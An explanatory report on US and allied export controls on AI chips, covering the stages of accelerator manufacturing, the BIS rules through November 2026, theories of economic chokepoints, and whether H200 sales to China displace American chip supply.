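# Aiming AI hardware controls at the supply stage that limits output

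## How AI chips are made and which controls apply at each stage

AI hardware controls are legal restrictions on the sale of AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models, and of the memory, machinery and services used to make them. The United States introduced the main set on 7 October 2022, mainly targeting China, and has revised it several times since. Japan and the Netherlands have aligned their own rules on chipmaking machinery with the American ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and administers the American rules, says their purpose is to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips.

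The supply chain for AI accelerators has five stages: making the tools that equip chip factories, fabricating the logic dies that do the computing, making the memory, packaging the logic and memory together, and assembling the servers. A few firms in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan lead at nearly all of these stages. A government that wants to slow another country's growth in computing power can therefore choose which stage to act on.

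### From fab tools to server

Nvidia and AMD, both American, design the best-known accelerators, and Huawei designs the Ascend line in China. All three lay out their circuits with specialised design software. *Where the Chips Fall*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) guide to the controls, lists the leading suppliers of this software as Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and the German-owned Siemens EDA.

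A chip factory, or fab, starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon. Shin-Etsu and Sumco of Japan are the largest wafer suppliers. Machines lay a thin film on the wafer, print a pattern on it with light and etch away the material the pattern leaves uncovered. They repeat this cycle dozens of times, with inspections in between. Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan are leading sellers of the film-laying and etching tools, and KLA of the United States leads in inspection tools.

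The printing step, lithography, sets how small the circuits can be. ASML of the Netherlands is the only seller of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, the newer kind. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older kind, use light of a longer wavelength and print coarser patterns. A fab can get round this by splitting one fine pattern into several coarse ones and exposing them in turn, a technique called multipatterning, which costs extra steps and machine time. TSMC of Taiwan used it for its early 7-nanometre chips. So did SMIC, China's leading maker of logic chips, for the 7-nanometre processor in a Huawei phone of 2023, as CSIS recounts. (The nanometre figures are names for generations of manufacturing process, and a smaller number means a newer and denser one.)

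TSMC and SMIC are foundries, which are fabs that make chips designed by other firms. TSMC makes the logic dies for Nvidia and AMD, and SMIC makes them for Huawei. Workers test each finished wafer and cut it into dies, and only the dies that function go on to the next stage.

A logic die running a large AI model must constantly fetch the model's parameters and write back results. Ordinary memory cannot keep up, so AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). To make an HBM stack, a memory maker takes dies of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, runs thousands of vertical connections (through-silicon vias) through them and stacks eight or twelve together. CSIS puts the gain in speed at more than 130-fold, from 25 gigabytes a second to 3,350, but the higher figure matches the combined bandwidth of all the stacks on one Nvidia H100, so it overstates the gain from a single stack. Three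 firms supply nearly all HBM. In 2023 the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung had 53 per cent and 38 per cent of the market, and Micron of the United States had 9 per cent. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* cites an estimate by Dylan Patel, who heads the research firm SemiAnalysis, that HBM makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

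Advanced packaging joins the logic dies to the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), places the dies and typically six to eight HBM stacks side by side on a layer whose fine wiring carries data between them far faster than a circuit board could. TSMC does much of this work itself, and specialist firms such as ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States do some of the rest. US rules call these firms OSATs, short for outsourced semiconductor assembly and test.

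Contract manufacturers, mostly Taiwanese firms such as Foxconn and Quanta, then mount the packaged accelerators on boards, often eight to a server, and add ordinary processors, network links, power supplies and cooling. According to CSIS, a leading data centre in late 2024 might hold as many as 100,000 accelerators.

### The binding stage

A car plant with engines for 500 cars and gearboxes for 300 builds 300 cars. Accelerators work the same way. Write L for the working logic dies a country can get in a year, H for its HBM stacks and P for the number of packages its packaging lines can complete. For a design with two logic dies and eight stacks,

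accelerators per year = the smallest of L/2, H/8 and P.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 1,000,000 logic dies, 2,400,000 HBM stacks and packaging lines that can complete 400,000 accelerators. It has enough dies for 500,000 accelerators but enough memory for only 300,000, so it can make only 300,000. Another 200,000 logic dies would not raise output, but every eight additional HBM stacks would add one accelerator until output reached 400,000, when packaging would become the limit.

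The binding stage is the one whose supply currently limits output, so more of any other input yields no more chips. In the example, that stage is memory. A control that cuts the supply of HBM by a tenth therefore cuts accelerator output by a tenth, while the same cut to logic dies doesn't reduce output at all.

Real production is less rigid than the formula. A designer who is short of HBM can fit fewer or older stacks and sell a worse accelerator. The penalty can be severe, since a processor that costs tens of thousands of dollars may spend most of its time waiting for data, but the chip still gets made. A firm with a stockpile of HBM can also maintain its output after a supply cut until the stockpile runs out. The formula omits fab tools because they provide production capacity and do not go into the chips themselves. Withholding a tool this year lowers L, H or P in later years but does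 not change this year's output.

### The legal instruments

The basic instrument is the licence requirement. A firm that wants to export a controlled item, re-export it from a third country or transfer it within a foreign country must first apply to BIS. BIS announces in advance how it will judge applications. Under a "presumption of denial" it nearly always refuses, while under "case-by-case review" it weighs each application on its merits. The requirement can apply to a destination, a use or a buyer. The rules on advanced chips and HBM apply to all of China, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the regulations). They also apply to Chinese companies abroad so, to use CSIS's example, Huawei cannot lawfully buy advanced HBM through a subsidiary in Vietnam.

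BIS restricts exports to all of China of tools that only advanced fabs need. It also restricts a longer list of tools, useful for both old and new chips, when the buyer or the fab's output is of concern. Applying these rules requires a definition of an advanced chip. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024), the definition BIS adopted in December 2024 covers logic at 16/14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors; NAND flash memory with 128 layers or more; and DRAM whose cells are smaller or more densely packed than a set limit.

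BIS uses a performance threshold to decide which finished chips to control. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The October 2022 rule covered chips that had a TPP of 4,800 or more and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia promptly sold China the A800 and H800, which kept the computing power of its restricted chips but had a slower connection. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test, kept the 4,800 limit for data-centre chips of any size, and added a lower limit of 1,600 for chips that pack their computing into a small area. HBM has a separate threshold based on bandwidth per square millimetre.

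Exporters need a licence to send controlled items to any buyer on the Entity List, whatever the rules for the buyer's country. In December 2024 BIS added 140 organisations to the list, most of them involved in China's chip industry. It placed 16 organisations that CSIS describes as Huawei affiliates under a stricter footnote, which covers more foreign-made tools.

These controls would achieve little if they covered only American-made goods, since the United States makes few of the machines and chips by itself. US rules have long covered foreign goods with enough American content, in most cases 25 per cent of the value. The foreign direct product rule extends them to goods that foreign firms make with American technology, even if the goods contain no American parts. In 2020 the first Trump administration used it to stop TSMC from making chips to Huawei's designs, on the ground that TSMC's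 fabs relied heavily on US tools. The same reasoning brings the HBM of Samsung and SK Hynix under US control. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), issued by BIS, extended the controls further, so that a foreign tool can now fall under US rules if it contains a single chip from a fab that uses US equipment. CSIS points out that this could conceivably cover every chipmaking tool in the world. BIS exempted 33 countries from some of the tool requirements, including Japan and most of the European Union but not South Korea or Taiwan.

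### US controls by stage, October 2022 to December 2026

| Date | Stage | What BIS did | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Finished chips, servers, fab tools | Required licences for the fastest chips and the computers that contain them, and for tools bound for advanced Chinese fabs | In force, with later amendments |
| 17 October 2023 | Finished chips, fab tools | Widened the chip thresholds, revised the tool list, extended restrictions to 43 more countries | In force, with later amendments |
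| 2 December 2024 | HBM, fab tools | Barred HBM2E and newer generations, added tools, widened the foreign direct product rule | In force; neither 2026 rule in this table is aimed at tools |
| 16 January 2025 | Logic fabrication, packaging | Gave foundries and packaging firms new duties to check whose chips they make | In force, tightened in November 2026 |
| 30 September 2025 | All stages, through the buyer | Extended Entity List restrictions to affiliates of listed organisations | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
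| 15 January 2026 | Finished chips | Moved H200-class chips for China to case-by-case review | In force |
| 19 November 2026 | Remote use of chips, logic fabrication, packaging | Required licences for data centres that serve Chinese firms at scale, and for chip sales to five more countries | In force; comments open until 19 January 2027 |

The background section of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) describes the first controls, from October 2022, as covering manufacturing items, advanced chips and the computers built around those chips. Controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) followed in December 2024. Until then, Chinese firms could buy HBM in bulk from abroad and pair it with their own logic dies.

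The January 2026 revision is the only entry in the table that clearly loosens controls. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and less powerful chips no longer face a presumption of denial, provided they were already on sale in the United States. JD Supra reports a TPP ceiling of 21,000, which also admits AMD's MI325X. According to Tang and Tran's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), sales to China also may not exceed half of the equivalent sales to US users or draw foundry capacity away from US customers, and the chips must pass through a US laboratory for testing, which allows the government to collect a 25 per cent tariff. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that the change applies only to exports from the United States,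 so re-exports and shipments from abroad still face a presumption of denial.

The November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), tightens controls again, this time on remote access, which lies beyond the five supply stages. Chinese companies that cannot import accelerators have been able to rent time on them in foreign data centres. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide such a company with more than 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains this threshold. Data centres that already provided this much before publication have 90 days, to mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand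 and Brazil. Sales to buyers that are headquartered in the United States, or have a parent company that is, are exempt from this requirement if the supplier files monthly reports. (Under an executive order on terminology, the rule uses "Super Intelligence" where older rules used "Artificial Intelligence".)

The new rule also affects foundries and packaging firms. Since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), they have had to presume that certain advanced logic chips are controlled data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. The new rule removes two of the ways to rebut that presumption for designers in China and a number of other countries. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold as a separate part falls outside the data-centre provision but keeps its own entry on the control list, according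 to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 would extend Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations, but it is suspended until 10 January 2027. BIS first stayed it for a year in November 2025, then extended the stay in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) ties the new date to the US-China trade truce, in which Beijing suspended its limits on rare-earth exports in return. BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme with tiers of countries, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

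The proposed Remote Access Security Act would write control over cloud computing into the export-control statute. The House of Representatives had passed it by February 2026, but WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) still described it as proposed on 18 November. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity as a service was not subject to its regulations, and had urged Congress to pass the bill, so a court could yet be asked whether BIS had the power to issue the November rule without it.

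The chip rules and the memory rules now work against each other. Every H200 that reaches China under the January 2026 policy contains HBM3E, a generation of memory that the December 2024 rule bars from sale to China as a separate part. A firm that can buy the finished accelerator doesn't need to obtain this scarce memory separately. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the policy would let Chinese firms buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable accelerators that Chinese fabs were likely to make in 2026, though Beijing has reportedly approved such imports selectively.

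If one stage of production limits a country's chip output, another government could in principle restrict only that stage and finished chips, and let its exporters sell everything else. Allied firms would lose fewer sales than if every stage were controlled. But the scarcest part may be easy to smuggle, or the target country may be close to making it at home, while a part that is plentiful today may take far longer to replace. It is therefore unclear whether restricting the scarcest stage gives a government more leverage than restricting another.

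## What makes a supply stage a source of leverage

Economists and political scientists have asked since the 1940s why only some traded goods give the seller's government power over the buyer's country. Most of their answers depend more on how easily the buyer can do without that seller than on how scarce the good is.

### Theories of economic leverage

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways in which trade makes a state more powerful. The "supply effect" is the direct gain from imports, such as materials for weapons. The "influence effect" is the power to threaten a partner with an end to trade. That threat is stronger when the partner gains more from the trade and would find it slower and more painful to replace the supplier. A dominant state could therefore structure its trade so that disruptions hurt its partners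 more than itself, as the economist Barry Eichengreen explained in a 2026 article on the book's revival. AI hardware controls mostly work through the supply effect in reverse, because their main purpose is to keep the goods from the target, whether or not it changes its behaviour.

Hirschman mainly studied pairs of countries, whereas *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) studies networks. In many networks a few members, called hubs, have far more connections than the rest, partly because newcomers prefer to join where others already are. A government with authority over a hub can collect information about the traffic passing through it, which the paper calls the panopticon effect, and can cut an adversary off from it, which is the chokepoint effect. One of the paper's two main cases is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative through which banks send each other payment instructions.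 By 2016 SWIFT served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and the United States and its European allies could exclude a country's banks from it if they agreed to.

A government also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to whoever runs the hub. The United States had many of the internet's hubs on its territory and used them for surveillance, but it lacked the legal means to make its internet companies cut off other countries. If the hubs are in several countries, their governments may need to act together. Some markets have no hub. Farrell and Newman's example is oil, which has too many sellers for any single point of control.

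They tested the theory on bank messaging and the internet and mentioned supply chains only in passing, so the theory needs some adjustment for chips. A bank joins SWIFT because other banks use it, but no fab buys a lithography machine for that reason. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2024) offers a mechanism that fits manufacturing better. In its model, economies of scale and specialisation make trade worthwhile, but they also give a dominant country more power by making its rivals poor substitutes.

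Edward Fishman, a former US sanctions official, wrote *Chokepoints* (2025) about how the United States uses economic chokepoints. The Strategist's *Bookshelf* review recounts his starting point, the Bosphorus, which an ancient power could block to restrict trade between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean. In *How are the US and China weaponising the global economy?* (Diggle and Bartholomew, 2025), Fishman defines an economic chokepoint as a part of the world economy where one country is dominant and there are few or no substitutes. By this definition, a large market share is not enough. A country that made 90 per cent of the world's clothing would have little leverage, because its customers could start making T-shirts within a few months. Policy Magazine's reviewer wanted more in the book on the role of allies, which matters for chips because allied firms lead at many of the supply stages.

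Saif Khan of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology applied the idea to chips before the American controls of 2022. Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, defined chokepoints as inputs that are necessary for advanced chips and, for the time being, available only from the United States and its allies. His list included EUV machines, the most advanced DUV machines, photoresists and chip-design software. He advised against unilateral controls on chips that the buyer can get from other suppliers. His definition does not depend on whether an input currently limits output, so it covers design software even when memory is the stage limiting a country's output.

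### Five tests for a supply stage

These accounts suggest five conditions that a stage must meet to give a coalition lasting leverage over another country's chip output.

1. The stage binds the target. Output must fall when the supply falls, either because the stage is already the binding one or because the control is large enough to make it so.
2. A coalition controls the stage. The governments that act together need legal authority over nearly all of the supply, and agencies that can use it.
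3. Substitutes are poor. The target cannot get similar results from a different input or a changed design.
4. Replacement is slow. The target cannot soon make the same input itself or find a new seller. Fishman told Diggle and Bartholomew that Russia took six to twelve months to replace the tankers and British-based insurance that Western governments had tried to use against its oil exports. He thought that alternatives to Chinese rare earths would take at least three to five years.
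5. Officials can detect evasion. During the embargo on Iraq from 1990 to 2003, naval patrols inspected tankers and sent suspicious oil to laboratories to find out where it came from. A control on a small, valuable part needs some equivalent.

How long a country takes to replace a foreign supplier depends partly on the control itself. Fishman argues that countries come to rely on a foreign supplier because they don't expect its government to exploit their dependence, and that once the government does so, they have a political reason to end that dependence. Farrell and Newman saw this in China, where Washington's decision to cut off the telecoms company ZTE in 2018 appears to have made Beijing reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers. Even a strong motive may achieve little, since by Fishman's account China has tried for more than a decade to reduce its dependence on the dollar, yet settles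 only about 30 per cent of its own trade in renminbi, up from 15 per cent.

### How far output falls when supply falls

The effect of a control depends on how rigidly the target's factories must combine their inputs. Suppose first that the proportions are fixed, as in the previous section's formula, but with any number of inputs. Write x₁, x₂ and so on for the quantities available, and a₁, a₂ and so on for the quantities each accelerator needs. Output Y is then

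Y = min(x₁/a₁, x₂/a₂, …, xₙ/aₙ).

Economists call this a Leontief function. One more unit of the binding input i raises output by 1/aᵢ accelerators, while more of any other input adds nothing. If two inputs bind at once, increasing only one of them doesn't raise output, but reducing either lowers it.

Cutting the supply of an input that does not limit output has no effect until the cut exceeds the surplus. If a country has enough of an input for C accelerators but makes only Y, output falls only when the cut exceeds a fraction 1 − Y/C of the supply. The invented country in the previous section had enough logic dies for 500,000 accelerators but enough HBM for only 300,000, so it would make fewer accelerators only if its supply of dies fell by more than 40 per cent. An 80 per cent cut would leave dies for 100,000 accelerators and reduce output by two-thirds, while the same cut in HBM would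 reduce output by 80 per cent. A small restriction therefore has to target the stage that limits output, although a near-total embargo can work at any stage the country cannot do without.

Most factories have some room to use less of one input and more of others. A constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function represents this. Let x be the supply of the controlled input and z the supply of all the others together, each as a fraction of its level before the control. Output, also as a fraction of its earlier level, is

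Y = [s·x^ρ + (1 − s)·z^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

Here s is the controlled input's share of total cost before the control. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily producers can replace one input with another. The function becomes the Leontief minimum at σ = 0 and the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = x^s·z^(1−s), at σ = 1.

If the supply of an input with a cost share of 0.3 falls by 80 per cent while the other inputs stay the same, then x = 0.2 and z = 1. Under fixed proportions, with no surplus at the start, output also falls by 80 per cent. In the Cobb-Douglas case, output falls by about 38 per cent, to 0.2^0.3 ≈ 0.62 of its earlier level. The table gives the results for other elasticities and for a complete cut-off.

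| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Fall in output after an 80% cut | Fall in output after a complete cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 80% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 100% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 38% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 51% |

In the Cobb-Douglas case, the last part of the supply matters most. An 80 per cent cut in supply would reduce output to 62 per cent of its earlier level, while a 95 per cent cut would reduce it to 41 per cent. When only a fifth of the supply remains, an additional unit adds about three times as much output as it did before the control. Smugglers thus have more to gain as a control tightens, and even modest leakage can undo much of its effect.

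An input's cost share matters a great deal when other inputs can replace it. In a Cobb-Douglas model, which allows such substitution, an 80 per cent cut in an input with a cost share of 0.01 lowers output by less than 2 per cent. If production requires inputs in fixed proportions, the same cut could lower output by 80 per cent.

### Olson's objection

The American economist Mancur Olson argued that planners of economic warfare paid too little attention to substitution, a view the economic historian Mark Harrison set out in a VoxEU column. During the Second World War, Allied analysts judged ball and roller bearings essential to German arms production. Between August and October 1943, the US Army Air Forces attacked the factories around Schweinfurt, which had about half of Germany's bearing capacity, and largely destroyed them. The Americans lost many aircraft and crews, but the postwar US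 survey of the bombing found that the raids had almost no effect on German war production.

Olson gave several reasons. German manufacturers had used many ball bearings where plain bearings, which have no balls or rollers, would do. They switched to plain bearings there and kept the remaining ball bearings for the uses that needed them. Germany also moved workers and capital from less important activities to rebuild the lost capacity at dispersed sites. This reduced the output of those activities, but war output hardly changed.

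The two production functions predict very different losses from such a raid. Under fixed proportions with no surplus, losing half the supply of bearings halves output. If bearings made up 1 per cent of the cost of arms (an invented figure), output would fall by only 0.7 per cent under the Cobb-Douglas function, which is much closer to what happened. Olson criticised Leontief's method for ruling out substitution, which made the loss of any one essential commodity look crippling.

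Olson extended the argument to food in *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963). Before the war, Britain imported more than three-quarters of its wheat and flour, fats, butter, cheese and sugar. By 1942 food imports were arriving at half the rate of the war's first nine months, yet calories per person stayed roughly constant. Olson concluded that particular uses of a good may be necessary, but the good as a whole is not. Econlib's *War and the Economic Concept of Substitution* applies the same reasoning to current sanctions and export restrictions, drawing on a 2024 article in *The Economist*. Most goods have at least some substitutes, so production continues at a higher cost or a lower volume.

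That last concession matters because AI hardware controls are meant to reduce volume. A government that wants to slow the growth of another country's computing power would count a 38 per cent fall in chip output as a success, but one that hoped to halt production would not. Fishman makes a similar distinction about Russia in his conversation with Diggle and Bartholomew. He considered it a stretch to expect sanctions to force Russia out of Ukraine, but he judges them a success at weakening its economy and arms industry.

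Olson accepted that substitution has limits. He thought economic warfare failed mainly against wealthy economies, which have many inessential uses to give up, and when it cut off only part of a supply. His example of a successful attack was German oil. Germany had no natural oil reserves and had built a synthetic oil industry as a substitute, for which it had no further substitute. Allied bombing in the summer of 1944 pushed synthetic output permanently below consumption, and in August Germany also lost access to Romania's oilfields. Harrison recounts for VoxEU that by the Ardennes offensive in December, German plans relied on capturing Allied fuel.

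The ZTE case also counts against Olson, at least over short periods. In 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American firms from supplying the company. Fishman estimates that American parts made up roughly 10 to 20 per cent of the bill of materials for some of its main products. ZTE bought its parts just in time and announced within weeks that it had stopped production. President Trump lifted the ban after an appeal from Xi Jinping. The ban was too short to show how ZTE would have adapted over a year or two, and a single company cannot draw on the workers and factories of a whole economy as wartime Germany could.

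### Substitution in AI chips

German industry used ball bearings in many products and could give up a large share of them. HBM goes almost entirely into accelerators and similar processors, so a country that loses part of its supply has few unimportant uses to cut. Logic fabrication allows more of the adjustment Olson described. SMIC makes both phone processors and Huawei's accelerators, and it could move some advanced capacity from phones to accelerators if Beijing accepted fewer phones. A Chinese memory maker could also switch from ordinary DRAM to HBM, but it would need the equipment and skill to stack and connect the dies.

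Designers commit to particular parts early. The logic die contains circuits for a specific kind of memory, and the wiring in the package has to match both the die and the memory. Switching to another kind of memory means redesigning the die, making new masks and testing again, which can easily take more than a year. In the short run, then, a firm making an existing accelerator has to use its parts in nearly fixed proportions. It has more freedom to choose different parts for its next design.

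Substitution becomes much easier if the buyer accepts a worse chip. Accelerators need less memory bandwidth to read a user's prompt than to generate the answer, so a chip designed for reading prompts can use slower memory. Huawei has used memory other than HBM in some of its products. Data centres can also replace one strong accelerator with several weak ones, but this takes more electricity, network equipment and logic dies, so it may not help much if logic dies are scarce.

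A control on EUV machines alone raises the cost of advanced chips but doesn't stop their production, because fabs can use DUV machines with multipatterning instead. This fits Khan's recommendation to restrict the most advanced DUV machines as well. A control on only the newest generation of memory has the same problem, because older stacks can partly replace it.

Replacement is slower than substitution, and chipmaking is unusually hard to reproduce. Khan counted more than 1,000 steps in making advanced chips, spread over many countries, and thought that bringing them all home would be very difficult and costly for any country, including the United States. He noted that only 8 per cent of an initial $12.7 billion in Chinese subsidies had gone to tools and materials, compared with 65 per cent to fabs. But a country can escape a control on one stage without reproducing the whole chain. If the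 coalition restricts only HBM, China needs to replace only HBM and the tools for making it, provided it can still buy everything else.

The production functions give a rough range for the effect of such a control on output. If HBM accounts for half of an accelerator's manufacturing cost, as Dylan Patel has estimated for Nvidia's chips, an 80 per cent cut in HBM supply lowers output by 55 per cent in the Cobb-Douglas case and by 80 per cent under fixed proportions. This assumes that HBM was already the binding stage and that Huawei's costs resemble Nvidia's. The fall would probably be near the top of the range in the first year, once stockpiles had run out, and would shrink as new designs arrived. The estimate applies only to accelerators made in China. Chinese firms that import H200s or rent computing power abroad would lose a smaller share of their total computing power.

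## Worldwide shortage versus control by a few governments

By March 2026, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had sold all the HBM they could make that year, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Governments can control HBM because these firms are located in South Korea and the United States, not because it is scarce, though people cite both facts as evidence that HBM is a chokepoint. Worldwide shortage and high jurisdictional concentration can each exist without the other. An input is in worldwide shortage when demand exceeds supply for every buyer. It has high jurisdictional concentration when one government or coalition can legally restrict most of its supply.

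| | Allied governments can restrict nearly all supply | Allied governments cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide shortage in 2026 | HBM | Ordinary DRAM |
| Control does not depend on a shortage, or no shortage exists | EUV machines, chip-design software | Server cases and fans |

Ordinary DRAM is scarce for much the same reasons as HBM, and allied firms make most of it. But CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, sells it too, and IFP notes that American PC companies have turned to CXMT for supplies. An allied embargo on DRAM would therefore leave China with a large producer of its own. By contrast, the Dutch government can refuse export licences for ASML's EUV machines regardless of how many orders ASML has. Design software can hardly run short, since another copy costs almost nothing to make.

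### What a shortage adds to a control

An order from China displaces another customer's order only when the factory is full. If the factory has spare capacity, it produces more and other customers still get what they ordered. A government that blocks a sale from a full factory therefore keeps the part from China and also frees it for another buyer, perhaps at home.

The supplier loses little, because it can sell the same part to the next customer in the queue. In November 2026 the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new US rule on remote access might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, responded by telling investors that total revenue would not suffer, because the company had a backlog of orders for newer chips such as Vera Rubin, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping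 Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). She had reason to reassure them, but Nvidia had reportedly already moved production capacity from H200s to Vera Rubin in March, while it waited for Beijing to allow imports.

A shortage does not determine which buyers go without. Suppliers may favour whoever pays most, and some customers have reportedly offered TSMC double the usual price for wafers. Chinese firms could outbid other buyers if no law stopped them. Legal instruments such as the foreign direct product rule give governments the power to exclude those firms, and they work just as well when parts are plentiful.

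A shortage is also temporary. Samsung plans to expand its HBM capacity by nearly 50 per cent by the end of 2026, and SK Hynix and Micron are building fabs that should reach mass production in 2027 at the earliest. Once supply catches up, these firms will again lose sales by refusing Chinese customers, which will give them more reason to lobby against the controls. In the meantime, high memory prices give Chinese memory makers money to expand.

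### When chips for China displace chips for the United States

IFP wanted to know whether selling H200s to China would leave American customers with fewer chips. It treated chips already in stock separately from new production. New production for China diverts capacity from US customers, in its analysis, if three conditions hold:

1. The Chinese and American orders compete for at least one of the same manufacturing inputs.
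2. At least one of those shared inputs is in short supply.
3. Manufacturers would otherwise have used the inputs to make chips for US customers.

IFP judged it highly likely that H200 production for China met all three in 2026.

Two chips can compete for an input in two ways. In "unit rivalry" they use the same part. The H200 and the newer, faster B200 both use HBM3E stacks eight dies high. Nvidia buys the stacks for both chips and can move them from one to the other without any change by the supplier. In "capacity rivalry" the chips use different parts made largely on the same equipment, which IFP took to mean an overlap of roughly 70 per cent or more. The H200 and Vera Rubin use different generations of HBM, but SK Hynix and Micron make the memory dies for both generations on the same process. To shift capacity, suppliers have to change what they produce, and they commonly agree HBM volumes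 with customers six to twelve months ahead. A short run of H200s would therefore affect B200 buyers well before it affected Vera Rubin buyers.

There is strong evidence of a shortage of wafers and memory. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in November 2025 that demand for its 3-nanometre wafers was three times what it could supply. This figure applies only indirectly to the H200, which uses an older 4-nanometre process, but the two processes share 85 to 90 per cent of their tools. TSMC is also converting older lines to 3 nanometres, and continued H200 production could delay that conversion. In memory, Micron said in December 2025 that it could meet only half to two-thirds of its customers' demand. Nvidia has reportedly cancelled new gaming processors for 2026 because of the memory shortage. Figures for unmet demand may be somewhat inflated, because customers who expect to receive only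 part of their order have a reason to order more than they need.

In packaging, Nvidia had booked 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, more than half of TSMC's projected output, and TSMC reportedly could not give Google all the capacity it asked for. The H200 is less closely tied to this shortage. Industry sources said Amkor, not TSMC, was packaging most of the H200s meant for China, and nobody outside Amkor knows how much capacity it has. The H200 also uses a different version of CoWoS from Nvidia's newer chips, although the two versions share some equipment.

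For the third condition, IFP pointed to Nvidia's move from H200s to Vera Rubin in March, and to its estimate that about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. It concluded that the roughly 250,000 H200s Nvidia made for China in early 2026 had probably taken capacity from American customers.

### How many B200s an H200 displaces

An H200 has six HBM stacks and a B200 has eight. If the supply of stacks is fixed, each H200 displaces 6/8, or 0.75, of a B200, and 100,000 H200s displace 75,000 B200s. IFP compared their processing power using 8-bit arithmetic, in which a B200 performs about 4,500 trillion operations a second and an H200 about 1,979 trillion:

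computing power lost ÷ computing power gained = (0.75 × 4,500) ÷ 1,979 ≈ 1.7.

The United States would lose about 1.7 units of computing power for every unit that China gained. IFP's estimates are higher for some other chips, at nearly 2 for AMD's MI355X and Amazon's Trainium3 and close to 2.6 for Microsoft's Maia 200. IFP described all of these estimates as upper limits because they assume that HBM makers cannot produce any extra stacks.

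Relaxing that assumption changes the result a good deal. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in the price of HBM leads suppliers to make ε per cent more and other buyers to buy η per cent less. A fairly small extra order then takes a share η/(ε + η) of its stacks from other buyers and the rest from new production. The table uses an invented value of 0.5 for η and assumes that every stack taken from another buyer would have gone into a B200.

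| Supply response (ε) | Share of stacks taken from other buyers | B200s displaced by 100,000 H200s | Computing power lost per unit China gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed supply) | 100% | 75,000 | 1.7 |
| 0.2 | 71% | 54,000 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 37,500 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 33% | 25,000 | 0.6 |

The loss exceeds China's gain only if at least 59 per cent of the stacks would otherwise have gone into B200s. A value of ε near zero is reasonable for 2026, because suppliers are sold out and new fabs don't open until 2027. IFP estimates that even Samsung's expansion adds only about 10 per cent to the world's capacity, and most of it is for the next generation of HBM. The same assumption would be hard to defend for 2028.

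The other buyers may not be American AI companies. If a quarter of the displaced B200s would have gone to other countries, in line with IFP's estimate of where AI computing power is, the American loss falls from 1.7 to about 1.3 units. Some of the memory may otherwise have gone into gaming cards. IFP accepts that the burden depends on which customers the manufacturers choose to supply less, and that if Apple lost wafer capacity, for instance, the effect would fall on buyers of iPhones and Macs.

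The ratio also assumes that HBM supply is what limits B200 output. If logic wafers were the limit instead, 100,000 H200s would displace about 50,000 B200s, because an H200 has one large logic die and a B200 has two of similar size. The loss would then be only about 1.1 times China's gain.

This arithmetic doesn't apply to H200s that Nvidia had already made, because nobody can remove their memory and reuse it in a B200. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025. Recorded sales of the H100 and H200 combined fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, which suggests that few customers wanted them at the going price. IFP found only weak public evidence that exporting this stock would deprive American buyers of chips.

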